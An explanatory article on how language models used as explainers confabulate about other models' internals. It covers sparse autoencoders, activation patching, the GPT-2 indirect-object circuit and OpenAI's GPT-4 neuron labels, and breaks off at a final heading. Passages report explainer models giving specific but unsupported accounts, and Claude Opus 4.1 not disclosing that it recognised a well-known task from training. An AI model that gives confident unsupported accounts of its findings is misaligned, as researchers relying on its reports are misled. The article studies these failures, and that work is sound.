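# Preventing language models from confabulating when they explain other models' internals

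## How one model explains another, and the ways an explanation can be false

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. To make each prediction, it computes long lists of numbers, and nobody decided beforehand what those numbers would represent. Researchers in the field of interpretability try to find out. Since about 2023, many of them have used a second language model, the *explainer*, for part of this work. They give it evidence about some part of the model under study, the *subject model*, and it writes a plain-English account of what that part does.

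Explainers write clear, specific sentences, but some are wrong, and the wrong ones read just as well as the right ones. A *confabulation* is a fluent, specific claim about a model's internals, or about the text the model read, that the explainer's evidence does not support.

### The parts that need explaining

Current language models split a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carry a list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from this list, called the *residual stream*, and adds the result back to it. In Gemma-2-9b, an open model from Google, the list has 3,584 numbers. An *activation* is any number or list of numbers that a model produces while processing a text.

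*Attention heads* move information between tokens, so what the model computes at one token can affect what it computes at a later one. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025), a survey of the field, mentions heads that attend to adjacent words, follow grammatical links or focus on rare words. *Neurons* work on one token at a time. A neuron multiplies its input numbers by learned weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. If the result is positive, the neuron is active, or "firing".

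Single neurons are awkward things to describe, because many of them fire on several unrelated topics. The usual account is that a model has more concepts to store than it has neurons, and so spreads each concept over a combination of them. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate small network that tries to undo the mixing. It turns an activation *x* into a much longer list *f* and then rebuilds *x* from *f*:

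f = ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec · f + b_dec

The W's and b's are learned numbers, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training penalises both the gap between x and the rebuilt x̂ and the total activity in f. The second penalty leaves only a few entries of f above zero for any one token. Each entry is a *feature* with its own direction in the space of activations. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) trained such networks on the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from the AI company Anthropic. The largest had about 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 were active on a given token.

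Templeton and colleagues found a feature that activates on the misspelt variable name "rihgt" in a short Python program, and on the same typo in two other programming languages. It doesn't activate on "turn rihgt" in an English sentence, so "typos" is the wrong label. "Typos in code" is also wrong, because the feature activates on division by zero and on invalid inputs to functions. They described it as responding to a broad variety of errors in code, but added that they had not shown it to cover every kind of error.

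### Why language models do the describing

That label took a person several rounds of guessing and testing. The largest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has 307,200 neurons, and Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, say a typical sparse autoencoder has 16,384 to 262,144 features. They also timed three interpretability researchers as they judged features in a purpose-built display that showed draft explanations. Each judgement took between half a minute and a little over a minute. At one minute each, one person working around the clock would need 213 days to judge GPT-2's neurons. At the same rate, the largest Claude autoencoder would take 22 years, even leaving out the roughly 65% of its features that never fired on a sample of ten million tokens.

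In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, GPT-4 wrote an explanation for every one of those GPT-2 neurons. The methods researchers have tried since, and a few older ones, fall into three families, which differ in how much the explainer is free to write.

- Filled-in templates. People write the sentence in advance and leave blanks, and the evidence determines what goes into them.
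- Descriptions scored by prediction. The explainer sees passages on which a component is active and writes a short label in its own words. A second model then has to foretell the component's activity from the label alone, and its success becomes the label's score. GPT-4's explanations belong here.
- Free text generated from activations. The explainer, in this case a *verbalizer*, takes the activation itself as input, in the place where a word would normally go, and writes about it. One recent type, the natural language autoencoder, learns to write text from which another model can rebuild the activation.

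### Plausible and faithful

An explanation is *plausible* if it convinces a reader and *faithful* if it is true of what the subject model represents or computes. Much of the discussion of these terms concerns models that explain their own answers. In that setting, *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) defines a plausible explanation as "coherent with human reasoning and understanding" and a faithful one as accurately representing the model's reasoning. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats usefulness to the reader as a third, separate quality.

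A true explanation can sound wrong. An expert in the study by Kim and colleagues found a feature that was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which had a feature of its own. The label "words in *sta-* except *state*" sounds like a mistake, but as far as the expert could tell, it was true. With language models, the common worry is the opposite, that a sensible label is false. Feldhus and Kopf judge that language models' explanations are more plausible than other kinds but not guaranteed to be faithful.

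Language models lean that way partly because of what they learned from. Agarwal and colleagues point to the huge amount of human writing in the training data and to the later stage of training on human feedback, both of which teach a model to produce text that follows human patterns of reasoning. Training also seldom rewards an admission of ignorance. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a strong open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They argue that such guessing survives because of how tests are scored. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess that has probability *p* of being right then earns *p* points on average, so guessing scores higher than "I don't know" whenever *p* is above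 zero. Developers tune their models to do well on tests scored like this, which produces models that are good at guessing and whose guesses tend to be specific.

Kalai and colleagues were writing about factual questions, not interpretability, but an explainer is often in the same position as the model that did not know the birthday. It sees a couple of dozen passages and has to say what they have in common, when the true answer may be "nothing much". In the study by Kim and colleagues, three experts labelled a small share of 16,384 features by hand, and a classifier extended each expert's judgements to the rest. Between 43% and 46% of the features ended up in the category for activity with no coherent pattern, and 45% to 51% counted as well explained. These shares are rough, because the classifiers' labels agreed poorly with a reference set that one of the researchers built with a language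 model's help. Even if the real share of patternless features is half as large, a faithful set of explanations would contain "no clear pattern" thousands of times.

### Four kinds of false explanation

Suppose a subject model reads the sentence "The ferry to Bergen leaves at nine", and an explainer describes what happened inside the model. The sentence and the explanations below are invented.

The simplest error is a false claim about the text itself, such as saying that a passage gives the price of a ticket when it doesn't. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) shows a real case, in which the explainer reported that the text contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" when the text was the start of a rhyme about a man and a carrot. Such inventions often stay close to the subject. For a passage about a historical dynasty, for example, the explanation might name a king whom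 the passage never mentions (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). Anyone who has the text can catch these errors by checking it. Anthropic worries that explainers may also invent claims about the model's reasoning, which can't be checked this way.

An explanation of an activation can be false even when its statement about the input text is true. Suppose the activation held only the name "Bergen", and the explainer wrote "The passage concerns a town in Norway", supplying the country from its own knowledge. The subject model might contain no information about where Bergen is, but the error is hard to see because the statement about the passage is correct. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested for this error with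 a control model that saw the input text but no activations. The control answered questions that earlier researchers had used to show that verbalizers work, such as which currency a country uses. With Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, both the control and a verbalizer trained to read the activations averaged 64% correct. Results on these questions therefore can't establish whether the verbalizer used the activations.

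A label can also be too broad or too narrow, as "vehicles" and "ferries" would be for a neuron that is active on boats of every sort. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports a feature that fires on the word "Hates" in film titles but was labelled "third-person singular verbs". Every "Hates" is such a verb, so the label fits all the passages the explainer could have seen, but the feature did not fire on new sentences written to match the label. Overly broad labels are a common complaint about explainers. They arise because many generalisations fit a few examples, and the one that sounds most like a concept is not always right.

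Lastly, an explanation may be right about when a component is active and wrong about what it causes. "This neuron fires on times of day and makes the model write times of day" is half false if amplifying the neuron makes the model write "sharp" instead. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly on text about business and competition. Amplifying it moved the model's output towards war. Phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war" connect the two topics, but the effect would be hard to predict from the activating text alone. The explainer model in a standard pipeline is shown only passages that activate the component, so it has no evidence about the component's effects. OpenAI acknowledged this limit for its GPT-2 explanations. A neuron that fires on full stops might signal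 that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might help to count sentences, and "fires on full stops" would be true in either case.

### Checking by prediction and by intervention

Researchers have two basic ways to test a description of a component. They can check whether the description predicts the component's activations, or whether changing the component changes the model's output in the way the description implies. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) call these the observational and intervention modes in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*.

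In its strict form, the prediction check requires that a neuron be active on all the texts that match the description and only on those. A label fails the "only" condition if it is too narrow, because the neuron also fires on texts outside it, and fails the "all" condition if it is too broad, because some matching texts don't activate the neuron. The "all" condition is harder to test because it requires matching texts from somewhere other than the list of texts that activate the component most strongly. Templeton and colleagues found no unbiased way to produce these on a large scale. They mostly tested the "only" condition by measuring whether the concept is present when the feature fires, and the label "third-person singular verbs" would pass that test for the "Hates" feature even though it is too broad.

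An intervention changes the subject model's internals while the model runs. The simplest kind is *ablation*, which sets a component's activation to zero, or to its average over many texts, to see what the model can no longer do. One activation may carry several kinds of information, and ablation removes them all. *Activation patching* is more selective. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with two prompts that differ only in the landmark they name, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in".

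1. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite the activation of one component with the saved value.
3. See whether the prediction moves from "Rome" towards "Paris".
4. Repeat for every component of interest.

Both prompts are English sentences about a landmark's location, so swapping a component that handles only English, or only the idea of location, makes no difference, while swapping one that carries the landmark's identity does. What a swap shows also depends on the direction of copying. If copying a Louvre activation into the Colosseum run spoils the answer "Rome", the component was *necessary* for that answer. If copying a Colosseum activation into the Louvre run brings "Rome" back, the component was *sufficient*. Neither implies the other. For example, when two components each suffice alone, spoiling one of them doesn't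 change the answer, so neither is necessary.

Researchers have found backup attention heads in real models, which do little until somebody disables the head that normally does the job. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup made up for about 70% of the loss. An ablation with a small effect is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is false. A positive result may hold only for the prompts in the experiment.

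Researchers can also raise or lower a component's activation and observe how the model's output changes, which they call *steering*. When Templeton and colleagues set the code-error feature to three times its highest normal value, Claude produced an error message for a program that had no error. When they set it to a strongly negative value, Claude gave the output that a faulty program would have produced without its bug. These results showed that the feature affects Claude's output, whereas their earlier tests with "rihgt" had shown only that it responds to errors.

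A description can do well on one check, predicting a feature's activations, and poorly on the other, predicting the feature's effect on output, or the reverse. Gur-Arieh and colleagues amplified a feature in Gemma-2 2B and collected the texts the model then wrote. They showed a judge model this set alongside two sets produced by amplifying other features, and asked it to pick the one that matched the description. Chance accuracy was one in three. For residual-stream features, the judge picked correctly 49% of the time using descriptions written from activating passages, and 57% using descriptions written from the words that a feature's direction makes more or less likely. The second kind of description did worse at predicting activations. For Gemma-2, descriptions that drew on both kinds of evidence beat the best single method by 6 to 10 percentage points on each check.

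## Fixed templates against free text for attention heads in GPT-2

Filled-in templates are the most restricted way to explain a component in English. *Causally Grounded Mechanistic Interpretability for LLMs with Faithful Natural-Language Explanations* (Mahale, 2026) compares template sentences with sentences a language model wrote about the same attention heads. The language model's sentences scored 99% for quality and the templates 60%. But the quality score doesn't measure truth, and the separate faithfulness tests barely distinguish the heads in the explanations from heads picked at random.

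### The indirect object task

Both kinds of sentence explain how GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) continues the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right next word is "Mary", the indirect object. Wang, Variengien and colleagues chose this task in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) partly because a simple procedure solves it: list the names so far (Mary, John, John), discard any name that occurs twice, and output the remaining name.

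They traced the procedure to a *circuit*, a set of components that together produce a behaviour. The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, and three groups of these heads carry out most of the procedure.

- Duplicate token heads work at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and signal that the name has occurred before.
- S-inhibition heads (S for "subject") carry that signal to the end of the sentence, where it steers the name movers away from "John".
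- Name mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

Researchers label a head by its layer and its place in the layer, counting from zero. The name movers are L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0. To test whether these heads copy names, Wang and colleagues calculated what each would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring words in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

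The usual measure of success on the task is the *logit difference*, which is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before it turns the scores into probabilities. Over 100,000 prompts, the difference averaged 3.56, and GPT-2 small preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

### Six heads and their percentages

Mahale looked for important heads with activation patching, the method illustrated earlier with the Colosseum and the Louvre. Here the corrupted prompt is one that makes the other name correct, for instance by having Mary give the drink. A head's *effect recovery* is the share of the gap between the two prompts that its clean activation closes when it replaces the corrupted one:

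recovery(h) = (LD_patched(h) − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

LD stands for logit difference. Mahale reports an LD of 3.36 for the clean prompt and −3.53 for the corrupted one, a gap of 6.89. The strongest head, L9H9, recovered 17.4% of this gap. Restoring L9H9 alone would therefore raise the LD from −3.53 to about −2.33, and the wrong name would still have the higher logit. The six heads in the explanation together account for 61.4%. Restoring that share would raise the LD to about 0.70, which gives the right name the higher logit but is still well below 3.36.

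### Measured words and asserted words

A template for this prompt might produce the following sentence. The wording is invented, and the brackets mark the blanks.

> The model predicts [Mary] because head [L9H9] attends to [Mary] and copies the name to the output ([17.4%] of the effect).

The words in brackets come from measurements. "Mary" is the model's output, and patching picked out the head and supplied its percentage. The rest of the sentence would be the same whatever the measurements were. Patching doesn't show that the head "attends to" a word, but the head's attention weights can be used to check this. "Copies" rests on the separate experiment by Wang and colleagues. "Because" is partly justified, since L9H9 does affect the output, but a reader may take it to mean that L9H9 is the only cause or the main one, which 17.4% doesn't support.

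Free text can go wrong in more ways than fixed templates. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.1 the results of patching and other standard measurements on this circuit and asked it to describe each head. Claude described L9H9 as a name mover, as Wang and colleagues did. It added that, in scenes of giving, the head finds the recipient by attending to whichever of the two people isn't acting.

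That description seems sensible for the sentence about Mary and John, but the standard prompts can't distinguish "attend to the person who isn't acting" from "attend to the name that isn't repeated", because the person who acts is always the one whose name occurs twice. Wang and colleagues had tried prompts that separate the two by adding a sentence that repeats Mary's name. In one example, John and Mary go to the store, Mary has a good day, and John then gives somebody a bottle of milk. John is still the giver, but both names now occur twice. GPT-2 rated "John" more likely than "Mary" in 23% of these cases, against 0.7% for ordinary prompts. When the extra sentence repeated John's name instead, the rate was 0.4%. If GPT-2 kept track of who was giving, repeating Mary's name should not have caused more errors. Claude's description also credits L9H9 with choosing the name, although the S-inhibition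 heads determine which name it attends to.

The template could not have produced this error, because it has no blank for a theory about actors and recipients.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Mahale tested faithfulness with two measures adapted from ERASER, a benchmark for explanations that highlight the important words in a text. Applied to a circuit, *sufficiency* is how much of the behaviour the cited heads produce without the others, and *comprehensiveness* is how much of it disappears without them. Expressed as shares of the logit difference:

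sufficiency = LD(cited heads only) / LD(full model)

comprehensiveness = (LD(full model) − LD(cited heads removed)) / LD(full model)

F1 combines sufficiency (S) and comprehensiveness (C) as 2 × S × C / (S + C), so it is low if either is low. The six heads had a sufficiency of 100%, a comprehensiveness of 22% and an F1 of 36.0%.

The sufficiency figure of 100% is hard to reconcile with the others, because heads that recover 61.4% of an effect should not, on the face of it, produce all of it. The 26-head circuit of Wang and colleagues reached only 87% of the full model's logit difference. An average of exactly 100% looks like a ceiling, which would arise, for example, if the calculation capped each prompt's score or counted only whether the right name came out ahead. Other explanations are possible but seem less likely. The effects of single heads need not add up, and a circuit can outperform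 the full model if it leaves out heads that push towards the wrong answer. GPT-2 has at least two such heads for this task.

Mahale attributes the low comprehensiveness to backup mechanisms, which GPT-2 does have. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. Backups therefore lower the comprehensiveness score of even a true explanation. Wang and colleagues used a more demanding test that allows for backups. They removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checked whether the two still performed alike. Most removals gave similar results, but a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal left a gap of 3.09 between the two, or 87% of the original logit difference, so even this well-studied circuit is incomplete.

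Backups can't explain Mahale's result for randomly chosen heads. The random heads had an F1 of 35.6%, only 0.4 points below the circuit's, and their comprehensiveness was higher, meaning that removing them did more damage than removing the heads that supposedly explain the answer. One possible reason is that a random set can include heads the model needs for any text at all. The method of removal matters too. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from setting heads to zero, so they instead replaced each head's output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names, which removes the information about who is who but keeps the grammar. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) compared the methods of well-known circuit studies and found that no two were identical, so percentages from different studies may not be comparable.

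Random sets of heads make a better control when they match the circuit in both size and layers. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes such a test on models that learn a task from examples in the prompt. In one version, keeping a random set of heads, or no heads at all, did at least as well as keeping the named heads. A larger set of 79 heads passed the test, keeping about 60% of the model's margin for the right answer, while a random set from the same layers kept almost none. Mahale's circuit has no comparable lead over chance.

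Sufficiency and comprehensiveness depend only on which heads an explanation cites. An explanation that cited the same six heads but misdescribed the function of every one would also score 100% on sufficiency and 22% on comprehensiveness. Even a large lead on these measures would therefore have validated only the list of heads. When the template and the free text cite the same heads, the measures can't show which is more faithful.

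Mahale also found no correlation between GPT-2's confidence in its answer and the faithfulness score (r = 0.009). This is only weak evidence that explanations of confident answers are no more faithful than others, because the score hardly separates the circuit from random heads.

### What the quality score rewards

The 99% and 60% come from a five-item checklist. An explanation earns credit for including things like percentages and names, and no item assesses whether its statements are true. Mahale's text and appendix give different versions of the checklist, but this applies to both.

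A language model that receives the head labels and percentages as input can easily mention them all, so 99% is unsurprising. The template's lower score partly reflects its wording and how it was filled in. Mahale's template has a blank for a percentage, but the example sentence omits it. Including the percentage would presumably have raised the score without any new knowledge about GPT-2. A free-text explanation with a made-up percentage would get the same credit as one with the measured figure. The checklist measures something close to plausibility in the previous section's sense, or perhaps just specificity, which confabulations also have.

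The comparison also used only 50 prompts, from two sentence patterns, and covered one task and one small model from 2019. GPT-2 answered all 50 correctly, so the comparison doesn't show what either kind of explanation looks like when the model fails. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which varied the names, places, objects and sentence structure, GPT-2 small answered only 79.7% of prompts correctly.

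Another drawback of using this task to test free text is that the task is well known. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 about the circuit without giving it any data, it listed the groups of heads, their labels and their functions. It had never mentioned recognising the task during the analysis. A correct explanation of L9H9 may therefore come from Claude's training data instead of the measurements. Claude also used the measurements, since its accuracy fell sharply when the researchers replaced more than 70% of the measured signal with noise. Below that level its accuracy hardly fell, which might mean that Claude was relying on its training data or that it could still detect the pattern.

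One remedy is to test explainers on circuits that nobody has published. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 84 partly artificial circuits, with 163 notes on what individual components do. Strong language models usually proposed hypotheses that fitted their observations, but they failed more often when testing those hypotheses. Their plans left out necessary checks, their code broke, or they stopped before settling the question.

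### Errors that a template lets through

A template prevents invented details if its blanks accept only measured values, but its fixed words can still imply a cause that the measurements don't support. Every sentence includes "because", so one about six random heads would read as smoothly as one about the real circuit.

A template can also give a head the wrong role if it takes the role from a table filled in beforehand. Mahale labels L10H0 a backup head, whereas Wang and colleagues list it as one of the three main name movers. Haklay and colleagues swapped the weights of two heads and measured how much the model's predictions changed, reasoning that heads with the same job should be interchangeable. Swapping L10H0 with the other name movers changed the predictions less than swapping it with heads from other groups. This supports Wang and colleagues' older label, and it tests the role itself,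 which sufficiency and comprehensiveness do not.

Published descriptions of a head's role can also be doubtful. Researchers had described one head in another small model, Pythia-160M, as a "previous-token head". Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. A template that uses the published label would repeat it every time, alongside a correct head number and percentage.

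Some true explanations don't fit the template. Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads pass on two kinds of information, the repeated name and the position where it first occurred. Inverting only the name information reduced the average logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77. Inverting only the position information reduced it to −0.99, so the wrong name now had the higher logit on average. GPT-2 relies mostly on the repeated name's position and less on the name itself. A template with blanks for heads, names and percentages leaves that out, and a reader would naturally assume that the model works with the names.

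### Programs, weights and weighted sums

Other researchers have restricted explanations in ways that make them easier to check. Huang and colleagues suggested writing them in a formal language instead of English. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) describes attention heads with short programs, which can replace the heads in a running model. If a program is right, the model should work as before. The results need to be compared with those from deleting the heads. In GPT-2, replacement and deletion gave nearly the same benchmark results until about half the heads had been replaced or deleted, so for those heads a good result was no evidence that the programs were right. The programs did better than deletion only for heads that affected the benchmark results.

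*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents WeightLens, a method that needs no explainer model. It describes each feature of a *transcoder* with a list of words. A transcoder is related to the sparse autoencoder and imitates what one part of a layer computes.

1. Multiply the feature's input direction by the vector for every token in the vocabulary, and keep the tokens with exceptionally high results.
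2. Find features in earlier layers with exceptionally strong connections to this one, and add the words from their descriptions.
3. Run the model on each candidate, and discard those that don't activate the feature.
4. Merge different forms of the same word.

Unlike a template, the third step removes words that fail a test on the model. If no words remain, the feature gets no description. WeightLens described 58.8% of features in GPT-2, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. Most of the features it left blank depend on context, which single words can't capture. Language models did write descriptions for the features WeightLens left blank, but those descriptions were poor.

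In Gemma, WeightLens descriptions matched or beat those based on activating passages at naming something that reliably activates the feature. The passage-based descriptions did better on whether the feature is active *only* on text that matches the description. All the methods scored low when Golimblevskaia and colleagues amplified a feature and looked for the effect its description implied. They suspect that other features compensate when any single one is changed, as backup heads do.

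Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, replaced the sentence with a sum. Their work concerns image models, but the form would suit any neuron. An explanation such as "w₁ × dog + w₂ × pet" predicts the activation for an image x as

s(x) = w₁ · P(dog | x) + w₂ · P(pet | x)

where P is the probability that the concept is present in the image. The weights come from fitting the sum to the neuron's real activations over its whole range. One neuron in the image model ResNet-50 is most active on snow and skiing, and more weakly active on dogs. Methods that look only at the strongest activations reported the snow and missed the dogs. This is a serious omission, because the 15 images that activate a neuron most strongly account for only about 0.26% of its total effect on ResNet-50's performance.

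The weighted sum predicts a neuron's activation on every image, so its errors can be measured. In ResNet-50, predicted and real activations had an average correlation of 0.38, twice that of the best earlier method. Oikarinen and Weng then replaced the real activations with the predicted ones and scored how well the network's performance held up. The weighted sums scored 0.07, on a scale where always using the neuron's average activation scores 0 and a perfect prediction scores 1.

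## GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 neurons, and the Stanford test of them

In May 2023, a team at OpenAI led by William Saunders and Jeff Wu published a method in which GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, writes a short label for a neuron in its own words, without a template. The method scores each label by how well the neuron's activity can be predicted from it, with no human reader. Most later methods for labelling neurons and features descend from this one.

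Later in 2023, researchers at Stanford tested some of the best-scoring labels. More than a third of the text that fitted a label did not activate the neuron, and half of the text that activated the neuron did not fit the label.

### Writing a label and scoring it

The subject model was GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) gives the size of the text sample and the form in which GPT-4 received it. The procedure has five steps.

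1. Run GPT-2 XL on 60,000 random excerpts from its training data, each 64 tokens long, and record every neuron's activation on every token.
2. For the neuron in question, pick the five excerpts that contain its highest activations, and convert the activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
3. Give GPT-4 each excerpt as a column of tokens with a number beside each one, and ask it to complete a sentence that begins "the main thing this neuron does is find".
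4. Give GPT-4 the finished label and some new excerpts without their activations, and ask it to predict the number for every token.
5. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

National Taiwan University's lecture slides on the method, *用 AI 來解釋 AI* ("Using AI to explain AI"), show these steps for one neuron. GPT-4 labelled it "words and phrases related to performing actions correctly or properly". GPT-4 then predicted an activation of 9 on the last token of the phrase "if their applications are executed properly". The label scored 0.42 over all the test excerpts.

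That number is the *simulation score*. If a is the real activation on a token, p is the predicted one, and ā and p̄ are their averages, then

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²)

where each sum runs over all the tokens in all the excerpts. The score is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real activations, and 0 if the two have no linear relation. Doubling every prediction, or adding 3 to every prediction, leaves the score unchanged, so GPT-4 can work on a scale of 0 to 10 without knowing the neuron's real units. Squaring the score gives the share of the variation that the predictions account for, once somebody has rescaled them as well as possible. A score of 0.42 therefore means about 18%, and a score of 0.8 means 64%.

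GPT-4 both wrote the labels and made the predictions used to score them. A label could therefore, in principle, score well because of an association that only GPT-4 would make, and such a label would be useless to people. OpenAI checked for this by asking people to compare labels, and the people preferred the higher-scoring ones. It is harder to rule out the opposite error, where a true label scores low because GPT-4 predicts badly from it.

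### The choice of test excerpts

Many components are rarely active, so random excerpts may leave step 4 with no activity to correlate. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a feature that responds only to mentions of Socrates or Los Angeles and is therefore active on about 0.01% of tokens. Five random excerpts contain 320 tokens, so the chance that any of them activates the feature is at most about 3%.

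OpenAI therefore also scored labels on five strongly activating excerpts mixed with five random ones. The Stanford researchers later examined this *top-and-random* score.

Half of the mixed excerpts contain strong activity and the other half usually contain little, so a set of predictions can earn a fair score by separating the two halves, even if it is wrong about which words matter. Chen (2026) measured this effect in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, using 400 neurons from OpenAI's published data, where the strongly activating excerpts always come first. A rule that ignores the label and predicts activity on every token of the first five excerpts scored 0.227, while GPT-4's predictions scored 0.160.

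For these neurons, knowing which five excerpts were the active ones gave a higher score than GPT-4's word-by-word predictions from the label. This doesn't show that GPT-4 cheated, since it predicted each excerpt separately and could not have exploited their order, and Chen picked the rule after seeing the data.

### The ablation score

OpenAI had a more demanding test, which replaces a neuron's real activations with the predicted ones while GPT-2 runs and measures how much GPT-2's output changes. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes, write the resulting *ablation score* as

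1 − E_x[JSD(m(x, n = s(x)) ‖ m(x))] / E_x[JSD(m(x, n = μ) ‖ m(x))]

Here m(x) is the probabilities that GPT-2 gives to possible next tokens throughout a text x. In m(x, n = s(x)), the activations of neuron n are replaced with those GPT-4 predicted from the label. In m(x, n = μ), the neuron's activation is set to its average at every token. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is 0 when they are identical. It is averaged here over the tokens of the text, and E_x is the average over texts.

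Suppose, using invented figures, that fixing the neuron at its average shifts GPT-2's probabilities by 0.010 and using the predicted activations shifts them by 0.008. The ablation score is then 1 − 0.008/0.010 = 0.2. Perfect predictions would score 1, and predictions only as good as the average would score 0.

The ablation score weights each mistake by its effect on GPT-2's output. If GPT-4 mispredicts an activation that makes no difference to GPT-2's next word, the score does not drop. But a label such as "fires on full stops" could get a perfect score of 1 while describing only when the neuron fires, not what effect it has.

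According to Atkinson and Feucht, OpenAI considered ablation the better test, but it takes a lot of computing, and correlation seemed a reasonable substitute. Nearly all the published scores are therefore correlations. Oikarinen and Weng compared the two scores in an image model and found that the ablation score grows with the square of the correlation. Correlation can therefore rank labels correctly while making weak ones look better than they are. If GPT-2's neurons follow the same pattern, a label with a correlation of 0.15 would have an ablation score of around 0.02 or less. OpenAI's results are consistent with this. Oikarinen and Weng report that most of its labels scored very close to 0 when OpenAI used ablation on random excerpts.

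### What OpenAI found

OpenAI labelled and scored all 307,200 neurons, and says the vast majority of the labels "score poorly". The average score was 0.15, according to the slides from National Taiwan University, and labels written by people averaged only 0.18, so GPT-4's writing was not the main obstacle. Either most neurons have no short, true description, or the simulation step is too weak to give one a high score.

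Just over 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8 by OpenAI's count, and the Stanford researchers later put the number at about 1,700, or 0.6% of the total. OpenAI found most of the neurons with these labels uninteresting. Lee and colleagues found that the thousand best-scoring neurons are mostly in the early layers. Scores fell with depth and fell steeply as the subject model grew, which is a drawback for a method eventually meant to examine the largest models.

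Some labels read well but score low. One neuron becomes active after a spelling mistake earlier in the text. GPT-4 labelled it "words related to general concepts, titles, and partial terms", which scored 0.14. Another neuron responds when a pattern breaks off, and GPT-4 labelled it "numbers, ordinal terms, and possessive constructions". In both cases, the words where the neuron was active probably had no meaning in common, because the neuron was responding to the text before them, but GPT-4 still described the words. Both labels are confabulations of the kind that a score is supposed to expose, and the score of 0.14 did expose the first.

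People who judge labels by eye may be less strict than simulation scoring. Five members of Lee's team rated GPT-4's labels for neurons that OpenAI had scored above 0.35. They looked at displays of each neuron's activations and didn't know which version of the prompt had produced which label. Labels from OpenAI's original prompt received an average rating of 4.4 out of 5. On a larger sample of neurons chosen by the same rule, labels from that prompt had an average simulation score of 0.23. Part of this contrast arises because Lee and colleagues had to use a weaker model than GPT-4 as the simulator. Still, the experts gave high marks to labels from which a language model could predict only a small part of the neurons' activity.

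### Attempts to raise the scores

One change that helped was having GPT-4 propose sentences that might contradict its label, then revise the label after OpenAI ran those sentences through GPT-2. In the example on the Taiwanese slides, GPT-4 first labeled a neuron "all", then changed the label to "not all" when the neuron didn't fire on new sentences containing "all". The original excerpts couldn't have revealed the problem, because the neuron fired on every one of them. This search for counterexamples is central to how later explainers work.

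More capable explainers also wrote better labels, though the gains were slow. Training a new subject model with a different activation function (the fixed nonlinear step in each neuron) also raised the scores, but this helps only people who can retrain the model they are studying.

OpenAI's prompt listed the neuron's activation on every token and averaged 2,338 tokens per neuron. Lee and colleagues instead gave the plain excerpts followed by a list of the words that activated the neuron most, which averaged 959 tokens. This raised the average score on random neurons from 0.096 to 0.125 when the older GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations, but the difference between the two layouts was not statistically significant with GPT-4.

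OpenAI made a much larger gain by searching for directions in activation space, meaning weighted combinations of neurons, that would be easier to describe than single neurons. It started with a random direction, labelled it in the usual way, adjusted the direction so that its real activations matched the predicted ones more closely, and repeated the cycle. In layer 10, the resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, against 0.147 for the layer's neurons. High scores were expected because the search adjusted each direction to fit its own label, and they don't prove that GPT-2 uses the directions. But the result does show that GPT-4 could write high-scoring labels for directions that were simple enough. Sparse autoencoders, which became the usual source of such directions, find them without using labels.

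### Broad labels and the stated limits

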